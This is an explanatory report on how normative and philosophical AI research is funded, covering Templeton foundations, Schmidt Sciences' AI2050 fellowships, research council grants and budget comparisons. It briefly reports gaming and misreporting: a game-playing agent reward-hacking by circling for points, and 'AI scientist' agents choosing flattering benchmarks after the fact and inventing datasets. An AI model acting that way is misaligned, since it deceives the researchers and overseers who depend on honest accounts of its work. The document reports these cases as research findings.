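# Who Funds Philosophical Research on AI, and How Their Priorities Compare with Those of Safety Funders

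## What is normative AI research, and how does it get paid for?

Normative AI research is the study of how AI systems, and the people who build and govern them, ought to act. One normative question is whether a chatbot may flatter a grieving user who wants comfort. An experimenter can count how often the chatbot flatters its users, but the count won't settle that question. Philosophers do most of this research, often with lawyers, political scientists and computer scientists. AI companies employ some of the philosophers. Research outside these companies depends on grants and gifts from a small set of funders.

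A typical question in normative AI research is what norms should apply to language-model agents, which are AI systems that use a language model and outside tools to act for a user. The MINT Lab (Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory), which the philosopher Seth Lazar founded at the Australian National University (ANU) and later moved to Johns Hopkins University, studies this question. Suppose an agent could get its user a refund by exaggerating a complaint. A normative researcher would ask whether the agent should do it, and what, if anything, it owes the shop.

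### Technical alignment, AI policy and digital humanities

Technical alignment is the field closest to normative AI research. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divided the task of aligning AI with human values into a technical part (how to encode values so that a system reliably acts on them) and a normative part (which values to encode). The technical part includes preventing reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. For example, an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Nobody disputes that it should have finished, so the difficulty is one of engineering.

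Gabriel gave two reasons to doubt the "simple thesis", his name for the idea that engineers can build a steerable system first and philosophers can supply the values later. The first is that the training method may favour some values over others. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, has much the same structure as utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. A right that no gain in total happiness may override is harder to express as a reward. The second is that if a system learns values from human behaviour, somebody still has to decide whose behaviour counts. This applies to anything trained on human examples, including today's language models, whereas the first reason relies on the kind of agent Gabriel had in view in 2020. Researchers have nonetheless put most of their effort into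 the technical part of alignment, according to the review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025).

Two funders can also both pay for "alignment" research and disagree about whether a given result is progress, because the word covers different normative ideals. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three ideals of alignment: systems that reliably do the tasks people give them, systems that do not worsen harmful social trends, and systems that do not take over from humans. Research that reduces a model's tendency to invent facts serves the first two ideals, but someone worried about takeover may object to it because it makes the model more capable.

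AI policy research covers the rules that governments and companies make and whether those rules work. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), for example, examines how different jurisdictions treat system-level instructions, the standing text a developer uses to configure a model, as something to regulate. It finds that policymakers often assume these instructions give stable control over a system's behaviour, which the technical evidence does not consistently support. Policy research can overlap with normative research, though. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) draws lessons from administrative law, but whether we should delegate is at least partly a normative question.

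Digital humanities is the easiest of the three to confuse with normative AI research in a list of grants, because it also pairs humanities scholars with computer scientists. It uses AI as a tool to study human culture or history. Schmidt Sciences' *2026 Humanities and Artificial Intelligence Virtual Institute (HAVI) RFP* gives as a sample question how food shortages during the American Civil War influenced food culture in the South. (An RFP, or request for proposals, is a funder's published call stating which topics, applicants and sums it will consider.) The same call excludes "ethics, policy, and governance research", so a philosopher could not use it to fund work on how an AI agent ought to behave.

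### Why joint work costs more than armchair philosophy

A philosopher working alone mostly needs time, which in practice means paying someone else to teach their classes. Joint work needs a team. Testing whether a language model weighs moral reasons well, for example, takes someone to write the cases, someone to build the software that runs them many times through several models, and money for the runs. MINT Lab therefore has a research engineer, several research fellows and PhD students, and visitors from computer science.

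The budget below is illustrative. The staff costs come from the Australian Research Council's *2026 ARC Salary and Stipend Rates* (2025), and the teaching relief is the most that one investigator may claim each year under the council's *Discovery Program Grant Guidelines (2024 edition)* (2024). The travel and computing figures are assumptions. The budget also assumes that the engineer is paid at the postdoctoral rate, which is probably too low for anyone with offers from industry.

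| Yearly cost (A$) | Philosopher alone | Joint project |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching relief for the lead philosopher | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Travel | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Postdoctoral philosopher | – | 126,886 |
| Research engineer | – | 126,886 |
| PhD student | – | 34,338 |
| Computing | – | 20,000 |
| **Total per year** | **60,000** | **368,110** |
| **Total over three years** | **180,000** | **1,104,330** |

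The joint project costs about six times as much, mostly because of staffing. Doubling the computing would add only 5% to the total. A co-investigator from computer science could claim another A$50,000 a year in teaching relief. A philosopher can therefore write a good paper on a sabbatical but has to keep raising money to run a laboratory.

### Who pays

Five kinds of funder matter most. The Templeton foundations continue the giving of the investor Sir John Templeton, who wanted rigorous research on spiritual and moral questions. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Wendy Schmidt, supports science and AI research. Universities sometimes spend their own money, including through "grand challenge" schemes in which staff from several departments work on one large problem. National research councils distribute public money across the disciplines,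 largely on the advice of academics. Safety funders are donors who fund AI research mainly to reduce catastrophic or existential risk (the latter meaning human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects), and they favour problems that others neglect.

Companies also give money, usually in smaller amounts. Lazar's *Curriculum Vitae* lists US$50,000 from OpenAI and US$10,000 from Google, but an insurer put A$350,000 into a project on the ethics of insurance.

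### How the money arrives, and who picks the question

Under an investigator-led grant, the researcher proposes the question. The Australian Research Council's Discovery Projects scheme accepts proposals from every discipline except clinical and other medical research. According to the council's *General Assessor Handbook* (2026), academic specialists write detailed assessments, a committee of academics with broader expertise scores and ranks the applications, and the council's board makes the final decision. A philosopher proposing to work with computer scientists should get assessors with interdisciplinary expertise or, if none are available, broad expertise. Grantees must report as their grant agreement requires, and anyone who has not filed satisfactory final reports on earlier projects cannot apply again.

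A fellowship works much the same way, except that the judges choose a person as well as a project, and the money pays that person's salary. The Council's Future Fellowships last four years and go to mid-career researchers, who pick their own topic and must submit the same kind of final report to the Council.

Gifts can give researchers even more freedom. Wealthy donors often give through a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity. The donor pays money into the account and recommends grants from it. The charity legally controls the money but normally follows the recommendations. The donor or trusted advisers can choose recipients without an open call or a panel of academics. In 2024 one such fund, the Survival and Flourishing DAF, gave Lazar's lab US$480,000 in unrestricted funding to support its work on sociotechnical AI safety, which studies AI risk by looking at a system together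 with the people and institutions around it. Unrestricted funding isn't tied to a particular project, so the lab has no promised deliverables to report on, though a donor who dislikes the results can decline to give again.

In a request for proposals (RFP), the funder sets the scope and researchers compete for grants within it. Schmidt Sciences' humanities call requires each team to pose both a humanities question and an AI question, and the funder's staff and outside reviewers judge the proposals. Applicants must set out in advance the intended outputs for each year and the outcomes hoped for at the midpoint and end of the project. Each winning team also sends two people to a meeting of grantees.

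A contest goes further, since the sponsor usually sets the exact question, appoints the judges and pays only for finished work. The entry also serves as the report. This arrangement suits a single author with an essay in mind but works poorly for a laboratory, which has to pay its engineers before it has anything to submit.

Internal university awards fall in between. For the *2026 Seed Grants* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), faculty propose their own projects, but the institute announces its preferred themes, which this year include the "spiritual dimensions" of AI. Proposals go through a scientific review and a separate ethics and society review. Winners get up to US$75,000 for a year and must file a final report thirty days after the project ends.

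Who formally chooses the research question doesn't always show how much the funder influences the research. Applicants with investigator-led proposals still have to satisfy assessors, who at the Australian Research Council give 15% of the marks for benefits, including a possible contribution to government priorities. Conversely, a narrow RFP may describe exactly what an applicant already wanted to study.

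### How to read a grant figure

Lazar's Templeton World Charity Foundation grant provides about twice as much per year as his Future Fellowship. The grant is US$999,886 over three years, or about US$333,000 a year. The fellowship is A$1,020,698 over four years, or about US$166,000 a year at an assumed exchange rate of 65 US cents to the Australian dollar.

Even the yearly amounts pay for different things. At 2026 rates, a Future Fellow costs the Council between A$196,328 and A$278,991 a year in salary and on-costs (an employer's expenses beyond the wage, such as pension contributions). Other spending comes to at most A$60,000 a year, according to ECRcentral's *Future Fellowships by Australian Research Council*. So roughly three-quarters or more of a fellowship goes to the fellow's salary and on-costs, leaving little for a team. A Discovery Projects grant, by contrast, cannot pay the investigators'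 salaries at all.

Overheads, or indirect costs, are what a university takes from a grant for buildings, administration and the like. Stanford HAI adds a charge of 8% to direct costs, so an award of US$75,000 leaves US$69,444 for research. Schmidt Sciences allows up to 10% of the whole budget, which would leave at least US$67,500 from the same award. The Australian Research Council pays no indirect costs on Discovery Projects, so a researcher can spend the whole grant on the project, but the university has to cover its overheads from other sources.

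The headline sum therefore omits some of the true cost. ANU's *ARC Salary Schedule* shows a gap of up to A$12,307 a year between what the Council pays for an early-career fellow and what the university pays at equivalent grades. The University of Melbourne's *FBE-Establishment Grant* can add as much as A$150,000 to a Future Fellowship. Free computing time from a funder is also left out of the headline sum. Partners' contributions can make the total unclear. Lazar's insurance project is listed as A$495,000 "with" A$350,000 from the insurer and A$100,000 from ANU, so the total could be either A$495,000 or A$945,000.

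The amount the Australian Research Council pays can differ from the amount it pledged, because it raises its payments each year in line with an index. By the factors in its *Grant Payments*, A$100,000 at 2022 prices becomes about A$118,900 in 2026. The Council pays a late-running fellow at the lower rates for the years it originally funded. In its worked example, a fellow 18 months behind schedule receives A$85,423 for the second half of 2024, the amount meant for the first half of 2023.

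The date of an award also doesn't always show when the money will be spent. Lazar's external awards for 2024 total just over US$2 million. That includes a US$500,000 grant from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, which was not available to spend in 2024 because Lazar had deferred the project until the move to Johns Hopkins. Most of the rest was for work that would run over several years.

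## What do the Templeton foundations fund?

The Templeton foundations mostly fund research on character, religion, meaning and the natural sciences. They have also funded work on AI for several years, usually because they want to know what intelligence is or how AI affects the people who use it. A philosopher studying how AI agents should behave can get Templeton funding, but normally has to connect the project to one of the foundations' older interests.

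### Three charities with one founder

Sir John Templeton (1912–2008) was an American-born Presbyterian who believed that science could reveal truths about spiritual reality. He founded three separate charities, each with its own money.

The John Templeton Foundation dates from 1987, according to Christianity Today. It is based in Pennsylvania and files its own American tax return, *Form 990-PF*, as a private foundation. It had an endowment of US$4 billion at the end of 2025 and gave away US$150 million that year.

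Templeton World Charity Foundation seems to work on a smaller scale. In *Our Mission and Strategy*, it committed US$100 million over five years to research on human flourishing, by which it means physical, mental, social and spiritual wellbeing. That is about US$20 million a year, though the foundation may also have funded other work.

Templeton chartered the third charity, Templeton Religion Trust, in 1984, but it has been active only since 2012, according to its *About TRT*. It is based in the Bahamas and looks for "more spiritual information", evidence of the benefits of religion, and new forms of religious practice. These aims leave much less room for AI research than those of the other two charities.

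The three charities jointly run the Templeton Prize, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups and their donors. But each makes its own grants, so it matters which of them a "Templeton grant" comes from.

All three foundations follow purposes that Templeton wrote down. Templeton World Charity Foundation's charter lists the core areas in which it may fund research, according to the foundation's account of its founder. Arizona State University's *John Templeton Foundation Grant Program* reports that the John Templeton Foundation starts from his "philanthropic vision" and his guidance on how to make grants. Templeton worried that later managers would stray from his purposes, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Donor's Divine Intervention* (2003) reported that he was taking steps to keep the fund on a spiritual course.

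In practice these purposes restrict topics more than disciplines or conclusions. Unlike an applicant to the Australian Research Council, a Templeton applicant has to show that the question falls under one of the founder's headings. The headings are broad. One is "character virtue development", and the John Templeton Foundation gives humility, curiosity and honesty as examples of such virtues. A project on whether a chatbot makes its users less honest would fit easily, but it would be harder to make the case for one on who should pay when an AI agent breaks a contract.

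### The Intelligence Venture

The John Templeton Foundation's biggest current commitment in this area is the Intelligence Venture, which will award over US$60 million in three years, starting in 2026. The money will go out through all six of the foundation's funding areas: character virtue development; individual freedom and free markets; life sciences; mathematical and physical sciences; public engagement; and religion, science and society. John Templeton Foundation's *Intelligence* lays out four themes:

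- **The story of intelligence.** How have philosophical and religious traditions understood intelligence, and how does it relate to agency, consciousness and personhood?
- **The diversity of intelligence.** What do cells, animals and machines have in common, and what, if anything, is special about humans?
- **The plurality of intelligence.** How do groups, from bee colonies to prediction markets, become more capable than their members, and why do they sometimes malfunction?
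- **The future of intelligence.** Should people speed up or slow down the development of AI, who should decide, and how could they design a future of "flourishing and wisdom"?

The last theme is the closest to normative AI research. It is also where the foundation says that "some" expect abundance from superintelligent AI and "others" expect extinction, without taking a side. A safety funder would start from the possibility of extinction and ask what might prevent it.

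The venture works out at about US$20 million a year, or 13% of what the foundation gave away in 2025. AI has to compete for that money with bees, cells and forests. The public launch in October 2026 gives some idea of the mix. Big Think's *Case Study / Intelligence Everywhere*, written by the media company that staged the event, describes six talks. Four were about dolphins, bees, animal groups and the evolution of cooperation. Only one, by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, was mainly about AI, and a screenwriter closed the evening by imagining a future among other intelligences. (By then the foundation was calling the venture "Future of Intelligence", as the first part of a larger initiative named Templeton Futures.)

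Each funding area also publishes its own topics for the year. In the mathematical and physical sciences, Tel Aviv University's *Research Grants- 2026* lists new physics beyond the Standard Model and the search for signs of extraterrestrial technology, neither of which will help a moral philosopher. Religion, science and society is more promising. The John Templeton Foundation invited three-year projects there on three topics:

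| Topic for 2026 | What the foundation wanted to know | Size of grant |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | What theology, philosophy and social science can add to the venture's four themes | From under US$260,000 to US$2.5 million |
| Meaning making | How people find and keep meaning during rapid social change | Under US$260,000, or US$700,000 to US$1.5 million |
| Imagined futures | How religion, philosophy and fiction shape the way societies picture the future | Priority to projects of up to US$260,000 |

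Applicants under the intelligence topic had to state which conception of intelligence they were using, "whether human, divine, or arising from other domains", and scrutinize it. The foundation encouraged them to compare intellectual traditions and to bring philosophical questions to people in technology and business. It did not require theology, so a secular philosopher could have applied, but would have had a weaker case without discussing intellectual traditions.

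The size of a grant matters as much as its topic. The smallest class of Templeton grant would cover around a third of the illustrative joint project in the previous section, which costs about US$718,000 over three years. A grant that small suits a philosopher who wants to write a book or hire one person for a while. A laboratory needs one of the larger grants. The foundation expected the biggest intelligence projects to distribute some of their money through subgrants or their own requests for proposals.

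Applicants first submit an online funding inquiry, a short form on the project's importance, approach, team, timeline and budget. Those invited then submit a full proposal. Arizona State University's *Two funding paths from John Templeton Foundation* (2026) gives this year's dates: inquiries by July 15, answers in September and October, and full proposals by December 4. The foundation has therefore only just received the full proposals and has yet to choose the winners of the venture's first large round.

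Most applicants will fail at the inquiry stage. The foundation counts more than 6,000 inquiries in 2026. It started 84 grants in the first half of 2025, and at that pace fewer than 3% of inquiries will end in a grant. This estimate is rough, since the venture may add grants and some grantees may be renewing old ones. Still, an inquiry takes much less work than a full Australian Research Council proposal, which makes the low odds easier to accept. A bigger problem is that the religion, science and society area will issue new guidance in 2027, so a philosopher who missed this year's deadline can't assume that next year's topics will include anything on AI.

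### What the John Templeton Foundation pays for when it funds AI

Before the venture, AI was a very small part of the foundation's giving. The John Templeton Foundation has published the titles and sums of the grants that became active in the first half of 2025. Outside the life sciences there were 74, worth about US$117.4 million. Two of them name AI in their titles:

- "Enhancing Character Virtues with AI Conversational Agents: Beyond Short-Term Subjective Well-Being", led by Louis Tay at Purdue University: US$3,591,675.
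- "Moral virtues and human flourishing in the age of AI", led by Anna Leshinskaya at the University of California, Irvine: US$257,797.

Together they come to US$3.85 million, about 3% of the total. The foundation gave nearly twice as much to a single programme on black holes at Harvard. A count of titles may miss some relevant projects. The foundation gave US$635,567 to the Wolfram Institute for work on "Causality, Observers and Computation", and US$1,587,771 to the Open University for a "digital study" of new religious movements and the good life. Either project might involve AI, though it isn't obvious from these descriptions.

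Both AI grants came from the character virtue development area, and both titles pair AI with virtue. This kind of research is about how AI affects people, which is partly a question for psychologists. But a view about human virtue can also imply a standard for how AI ought to behave. For example, if a good conversational agent should build its user's character, "beyond short-term subjective well-being", then making a grieving user feel better in the moment is not enough to justify a chatbot's flattery.

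The grants of 2026 are more varied. The foundation has given the University of Oxford £1.6 million for God and the Machine, a three-year project in its theology faculty that starts in December 2026. Half of the project will use experiments to study how language models handle theological texts, and the other half will examine how AI systems are changing people's desires, beliefs and political loyalties. The faculty is hiring a full-time researcher in language models, one full-time theologian and one half-time theologian, so the project is a real collaboration between theologians and technical staff. But in its announcement, the faculty bases the project on the contestable premise that language models differ in kind from human interpreters because they do not take part in the world as people do. Some philosophers would have wanted the experiments to help settle whether this is true.

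The John Templeton Foundation is paying for teaching at the University of Notre Dame. *John Templeton Foundation awards Institute for Ethics and the Common Good* (Heinzekehr, 2026) describes a US$2.04 million grant to help more than 50 academics develop courses on human flourishing in the age of AI. The grant provides at most about US$40,000 per academic and covers a three-week summer residency and a year of course development. Academics from any discipline may apply, but every course must be rooted in virtue ethics, which starts from what a person of good character would do rather than from rules or consequences. The institute also wants the courses to focus on dignity, embodiment, love, transcendence and agency. The framework is Notre Dame's own and predates the grant, but the foundation has chosen to fund its spread to dozens of classrooms.

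The foundation also funds science related to this subject, including an institute at the University of Rochester that studies the physics of agency and its possible limits in AI. It funds research on consciousness as well.

### Diverse Intelligences

Templeton World Charity Foundation's interest in AI grew out of its interest in animal intelligence. Its Diverse Intelligences programme compares how humans, other animals and machines think, learn and solve problems. Biologists who study bees and philosophers who study language models can both apply, and the foundation would like them to exchange ideas.

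In *Beyond the Turing Test*, one part of the programme, Templeton World Charity Foundation asks for a way to compare human and machine intelligence by more than their behaviour. In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. The machine passes if its answers are good enough, whatever goes on inside it. The foundation thinks the test has led researchers to concentrate on what humans and machines can both do. It wants them to study differences too, and to relate the two kinds of intelligence to their underlying hardware. It also lists questions for moral philosophers, such as which roles suit which kinds of intelligence and whether damaging a machine or turning it off could ever wrong the machine.

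The foundation rules out several kinds of project:

- those that mainly ask whether humans and machines perform the same function;
- those that assume intelligence or consciousness is disembodied or made of an immaterial substance;
- those with obvious commercial value, or that other major funders would normally cover;
- those that mainly develop new computing technology.

The first two exclusions matter most to philosophers. The first restricts functionalists, who hold that having a mind is a matter of having states that play the right roles, whatever the hardware. They could still apply, but not with a project that mainly checks for matching functions. The second excludes anyone who starts from the existence of an immaterial soul, which may surprise readers who expect Templeton to favour religious views of the mind. As an exception to the third, the foundation will share the cost of a project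 that another funder would normally cover, provided its own money goes to elements such as morality or ethics. A computer scientist with a research council grant could use this to add a philosopher to the team.

More recently, the programme has funded research hubs. The search site Granted AI describes two-year grants of up to US$800,000 each, with at least US$1 million in follow-on funding for the strongest hubs. Macquarie University in Sydney won US$797,006 for September 2025 to August 2027. The university's *Minds meet machines in new $1.2m Macquarie research hub* (2025) names Princeton and St Andrews as hosts of the other two.

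The Macquarie hub has four research themes, including how natural and artificial minds compare and how institutions can best combine human and machine judgement. But very little of the money goes to long research projects. According to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Minds and Intelligences*, the hub funds short fellowships, workshops, regional events and an archive of shared knowledge, with priority for researchers early in their careers or returning from a break. This is field-building, which is spending meant to increase the number of people who work on a subject. The hub costs less than the foundation's grant to Seth Lazar's laboratory, and Macquarie has to spread the money across a much wider network.

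The foundation has also funded AI work outside Diverse Intelligences. From November 2023 to October 2025 it supported a pilot at Reuben College, Oxford, on whether advanced AI can help human development. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *AI and Human Flourishing* describes three parts of the pilot: empirical work to identify the main features of human development, normative work to define ideal development, and technical work on what AI can do. The normative work gave philosophers a clear role. A psychologist can measure whether children who use a chatbot become more independent, but how much independence is good for a child is a philosophical question.

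The follow-on grant gives them less to do. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Generation AI* describes an 18-month project, starting in May 2026, with US$236,995 in funding. The team will encourage more rigorous studies of AI and children, develop measures of flourishing that work inside an app, and build prototype infrastructure for faster trials. The team already has a list of virtuous habits that AI should support, including critical thinking, wisdom and loving relationships, and none of the new work examines which habits belong on it. The team's reason for the change, that developers have little good evidence on how AI affects children, is reasonable enough. But the change shows how a project can begin with a normative question and then spend its next grant on measurement.

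Some of the foundation's smaller grants put humanities scholars closer to AI development. Through the Berggruen Institute, it paid for the philosopher Jacob Browning to work in Yann LeCun's laboratory at New York University. LeCun was then also chief scientist of Facebook's AI research group. Browning's job was to offer cautions and point out philosophical questions the engineers might miss. A grant to the University of Cambridge supported research on how different cultures tell stories about AI.

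Templeton World Charity Foundation's *The Future of Intelligence* describes a workshop on long-term scenarios that would use human flourishing as a lens "to counter the heavy influence of dystopian thinking". The workshop would still address risk, since participants would also look for things that could limit flourishing. But a safety funder would be unlikely to describe too much worry as the problem to fix.

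### The 2025–26 call for ideas

It is unclear how much longer Templeton World Charity Foundation will fund this work. In November 2025 it announced that its five-year focus on flourishing was ending and asked researchers worldwide what it should fund next. According to its *TWCF Requests Bold Research Ideas* (2025), the foundation expected to choose three or four priorities and spend US$5 million to US$20 million on each over five to seven years. The total could therefore be from US$15 million to US$80 million.

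Researchers had until February 13, 2026 to send a pitch of a few hundred words. The foundation promised to involve the people whose ideas it chose in designing the new programmes, but did not guarantee them funding. It said it would welcome risky and contrarian ideas, especially from people early in their careers. It has previously published promising ideas that it could not fund so that other donors could find them.

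The foundation accepted ideas on any theme within its mission and gave three clusters as examples: the fundamental nature of reality, what it means to be human, and the divine and human responses to it. It mentioned quantum physics, the origins of life, forgiveness and the nature of God, but not AI. A proposal about AI could have fitted the second cluster, but Diverse Intelligences has no guaranteed place in the next strategy.

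The foundation had apparently not announced its new priorities by early December 2026. It has continued to make grants under the old headings, including the Generation AI grant in May. The result of the call matters a good deal to the Macquarie hub, which plans to become self-sustaining but would presumably still want follow-on funding.

### The dispute over Templeton money

Scientists and philosophers have argued for decades about whether to accept money from the Templeton charities. The simplest complaint is that the charities favour religion, and in one sense they plainly do. Of the US$117.4 million in the 2025 list, about 28% went either to the religion, science and society area or to other projects whose title or recipient names God, faith, spirituality or a particular religion. One grant of US$1,761,772 was for finding new readers for the religious magazine *First Things*. The foundations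 say openly that their founder wanted money to go to religion.

The more serious charge is that the foundations use the prestige of science to make religion look better supported than it is. Richard Dawkins, in *The God Delusion* (2006), described the Templeton Prize as money that usually goes to a scientist willing to say something nice about religion. The biologist Jerry Coyne made a similar complaint in 2011, when the astronomer Martin Rees accepted the prize. That year Sunny Bains, in *Questioning the Integrity of the John Templeton Foundation*, accused the foundation of cronyism in its awards and of dropping religious language while keeping a religious agenda.

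In *The Templeton Foundation: A Skeptic's Take* (2006), the science writer John Horgan described taking a Templeton fellowship for journalists and telling a foundation official that humanity would, with luck, outgrow religion. The official replied that someone with those opinions should not have accepted the fellowship. This was one conversation twenty years ago, and Horgan was free to publish it, but it suggests how a grantee might feel unwelcome without anybody giving an order.

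The foundations and their defenders have three main replies, the first of which is that outside experts review their grants. Templeton World Charity Foundation has independent experts review all its grants, and it requires scientific projects to use established methods and be open to falsification. Its vice president, Nick Higgs, said, "We don't fund ideas that aren't open to being wrong." Such review should catch bad science, but it does less to correct a slant in the choice of topics, because the foundation picks those before reviewers see any proposals.

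Defenders also point out that unbelievers win Templeton money. Rees has no religious beliefs, and the John Templeton Foundation supports a project on godless religion at the University of St Andrews. These cases are evidence against a religious test for grantees. Any slant towards believers may come largely from who applies. Christianity Today's *Philanthropist Sir John Templeton Dies* quotes Joel Carpenter, a former religion officer at another large charity, who said that Templeton had pushed for grants to be theologically inclusive, but that the people most interested in science and religion were traditional orthodox Christians.

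The defenders' last reply, that the foundations do not control results, has good evidence behind it. The John Templeton Foundation paid most of the cost of a trial of whether prayers by strangers help people recover from heart bypass surgery, and the trial's unwelcome findings were published in 2006. Among patients who did not know whether anyone was praying for them, 52% of those who were prayed for had complications, compared with 51% of those who were not. Among patients who knew that strangers were praying for them, 59% had complications.

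Philosophy has no measured outcome such as a complication rate, so a funder's pressure on a philosopher's conclusions would be harder to detect. The closest comparable case may be the US$5 million that the foundation gave John Martin Fischer of the University of California, Riverside, in 2012 to study immortality. Fischer and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin later argued in *Near-Death Experiences* (2016) that such experiences give no good reason to believe in the supernatural.

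Peer review and academic freedom do not answer the physicist Sean Carroll's objection, which does not depend on Templeton interfering with research. In a 2013 article for *Slate*, Carroll argued that scientists who take Templeton money lend their respectability to the idea that science and religion are two paths to the same truth. He thinks this idea is false, and the better the funded research is, the more respectability it lends the idea. People who think that science and religion are compatible, or that the source of a grant is not evidence of the grantee's views, have little reason to accept his argument.

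For philosophers of AI, the most important issue in these calls is probably materialism. In its 2025 call, Templeton World Charity Foundation asked for "holistic science", which it describes as the opposite of reductive materialism, the view that basic physical components can explain everything. Yet *Beyond the Turing Test* excludes projects that assume an immaterial mind, and describes that assumption as incompatible with empirical research on the subject. The two positions are consistent, since one can hold that minds are physical and still deny that physics alone will explain them. But a philosopher who thinks that a language model and a human brain are both just physical mechanisms, and that this settles most of what matters about them, would have found *Beyond the Turing Test* easier to answer than the 2025 call.

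## What does Schmidt Sciences fund?

Schmidt Sciences mostly funds natural science and technical research on AI. Three of its programmes are relevant to philosophers. AI2050, a fellowship scheme, is the only one that regularly funds normative AI research. The Humanities and AI Virtual Institute (HAVI) funds AI tools that help humanities scholars. The Science of Trustworthy AI funds technical safety research, with a few openings for philosophers with a technical partner.

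### The founders

Schmidt Sciences funds work on AI, astrophysics, biosciences and climate, and supports individual scientists across disciplines. Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded it in 2024 to take over the science work of an earlier venture, Schmidt Futures. Eric Schmidt became Google's chief executive in 2001 and held senior posts there or at its parent company, Alphabet, until 2020. In January 2026 the Schmidts announced that they would pay for a space telescope and three observatories on the ground.

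Eric Schmidt co-chairs AI2050, so the programme can change direction whenever his priorities change, unlike funding tied to the purposes of the late Sir John Templeton, who can no longer revise them.

### AI2050 and its hard problems

The Schmidts have committed US$125 million over five years to AI2050, which began in 2022. Fellows start by imagining that it is 2050 and AI has turned out to be "hugely beneficial to society", and then have to explain what happened.

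Nobody can apply. Schmidt Sciences chooses fellows through closed nominations, usually about five senior researchers and fifteen early-career ones each year, and requires them to publish their work openly. Fellows can also ask for computing time and for money to work together. By November 2025 they had started 17 collaborations, including an international seminar for philosophers working on normative aspects of AI. (Seth Lazar's laboratory has had US$50,000 from AI2050 for philosophy workshops.)

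Each fellow works on at least one of ten "hard problems". The list is the work of AI2050's other co-chair, James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. Manyika, in *Working List of Hard Problems in AI*, counts a problem as solved if researchers make dramatic advances on it or stay well ahead of it. Four of the ten have the most room for normative questions:

| Hard problem | What it covers | A normative question that would fit |
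|---|---|---|
| 3 | Safety, control and alignment of increasingly powerful AI | Whose values should a system follow when its users disagree? |
| 6 | Access, participation and agency, especially for people with no part in developing AI | Who is entitled to a say in how a company trains its models? |
| 9 | Helping governments and other institutions keep up with AI | Which decisions should officials never hand over? |
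| 10 | What it means to be human in the age of AI | What would make a life go well if nobody had to work? |

The other six problems cover building more capable AI, the faults of current systems, the use of AI on problems such as disease and climate change, economics, responsible deployment, and competition between countries and companies. Some also have a normative side; the one on current faults, for example, includes fairness.

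But normative questions are a small part of the list. The word "normativity" comes last among the examples for problem 3, after self-improving systems and catastrophic risks, and Manyika doesn't explain it. Problem 10, the most philosophical, is based on John Maynard Keynes's worry about how people will use their leisure once they no longer have to struggle for a living. None of the ten problems mentions whether an AI system could be conscious or matter morally for its own sake. Manyika last updated the list in June 2023 and never meant it to be complete.

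A list this broad would let in almost anything, so the choice of fellows is better evidence of what AI2050 wants. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* names 99 fellows up to the 2025 cohort, about eight of them philosophers:

| Cohort | Fellows | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 | Sina Fazelpour, John Tasioulas, Karina Vold, John Zerilli |
| 2023 | 26 | Linda Eggert, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Tobias Rees |
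| 2024 | 25 | Raphaël Millière |
| 2025 | 28 | None |

The total would be six without Zerilli, who is also a legal scholar, and Rees, who is also an anthropologist. Either way, the number has fallen every year. If the eight had been assigned to cohorts at random, there would have been about a 6% chance of none in 2025. Chance could explain that year, but a steady fall looks more like a change in who gets nominated or chosen. Schmidt Sciences (2025) emphasized AI scientists, safer models and biomedical research when it announced the 2025 fellows.

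The 2026 cohort has at least one philosopher, David Danks of the University of Virginia. The cohort has 28 fellows, which brings the total to 127, according to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers.

A count of philosophers leaves out some relevant work by people in other fields. Sheila McIlraith, a computer scientist and 2025 senior fellow, wants to build AI that understands people's beliefs and intentions and takes their welfare and agency into account. Someone on the project will have to decide what taking a person's agency into account requires.

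### What the philosophers do with the money

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, of Carnegie Mellon University, uses philosophy, game theory and systems theory to study value alignment in language models. In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Kasirzadeh argued that anyone who talks about "alignment" has already taken a moral position on which actions and values are good.

Some of this work is experimental. With researchers from the AI company Hugging Face and the University of Amsterdam, Kasirzadeh built a multilingual set of prompts on subjects such as immigration and disability rights, and used it to test models from different parts of the world. Qwen, from a Chinese company, refused to answer four times as often as Mistral, from a French one. A model might also agree with a statement in English and disagree with it in Turkish. These results cast doubt on the assumption that a model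 has one stable set of values. They don't show which answers were right, and Kasirzadeh says the problem of how to choose among values remains unsolved.

Kasirzadeh and colleagues have also tested "AI scientists", agents that try to automate research from hypothesis to finished paper. Schmidt Sciences' *When Machines Learn to Imitate Science* reports that some of these systems picked flattering benchmarks after they had their results, and some invented whole datasets. The normative part was easier here because nobody thinks scientists should be allowed to make up data, but it was difficult to detect what the systems had done.

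Linda Eggert, a moral philosopher at Stanford, works on the ethics of delegating decisions to AI. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* on Eggert, the project explores how to justify a right against automated decision-making. For example, if a bank's system refuses someone a loan that a human official with the same file would also have refused, does the applicant have any complaint about how the bank decided? A philosopher can work on this without an engineer. Early-career fellows in Eggert's cohort could receive up to US$300,000 over two years, which can cover much of a project whose main cost is one person's time.

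Danks has US$1 million over three years to study how people and AI systems change each other's values. UVA School of Data Science's *David Danks Awarded AI2050 Senior Fellowship* describes a possible feedback loop in which people shape AI to fit their values, the AI changes those values, and people then shape the next system to fit the changed values. This makes it harder to say what would count as success. If people who use a chatbot for company come to prefer it to their friends, the chatbot gives them what they want, but it also helped create that preference. Danks intends to offer practical guidance on design and governance.

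### The Humanities and AI Virtual Institute

HAVI funds digital humanities research that may in turn improve AI. Brent Seales, a computer scientist at the University of Kentucky, leads it. According to the university, HAVI's first two awards went to the Sorbonne, for a study of Eugène Delacroix's paintings, and to a heritage science laboratory at Kentucky.
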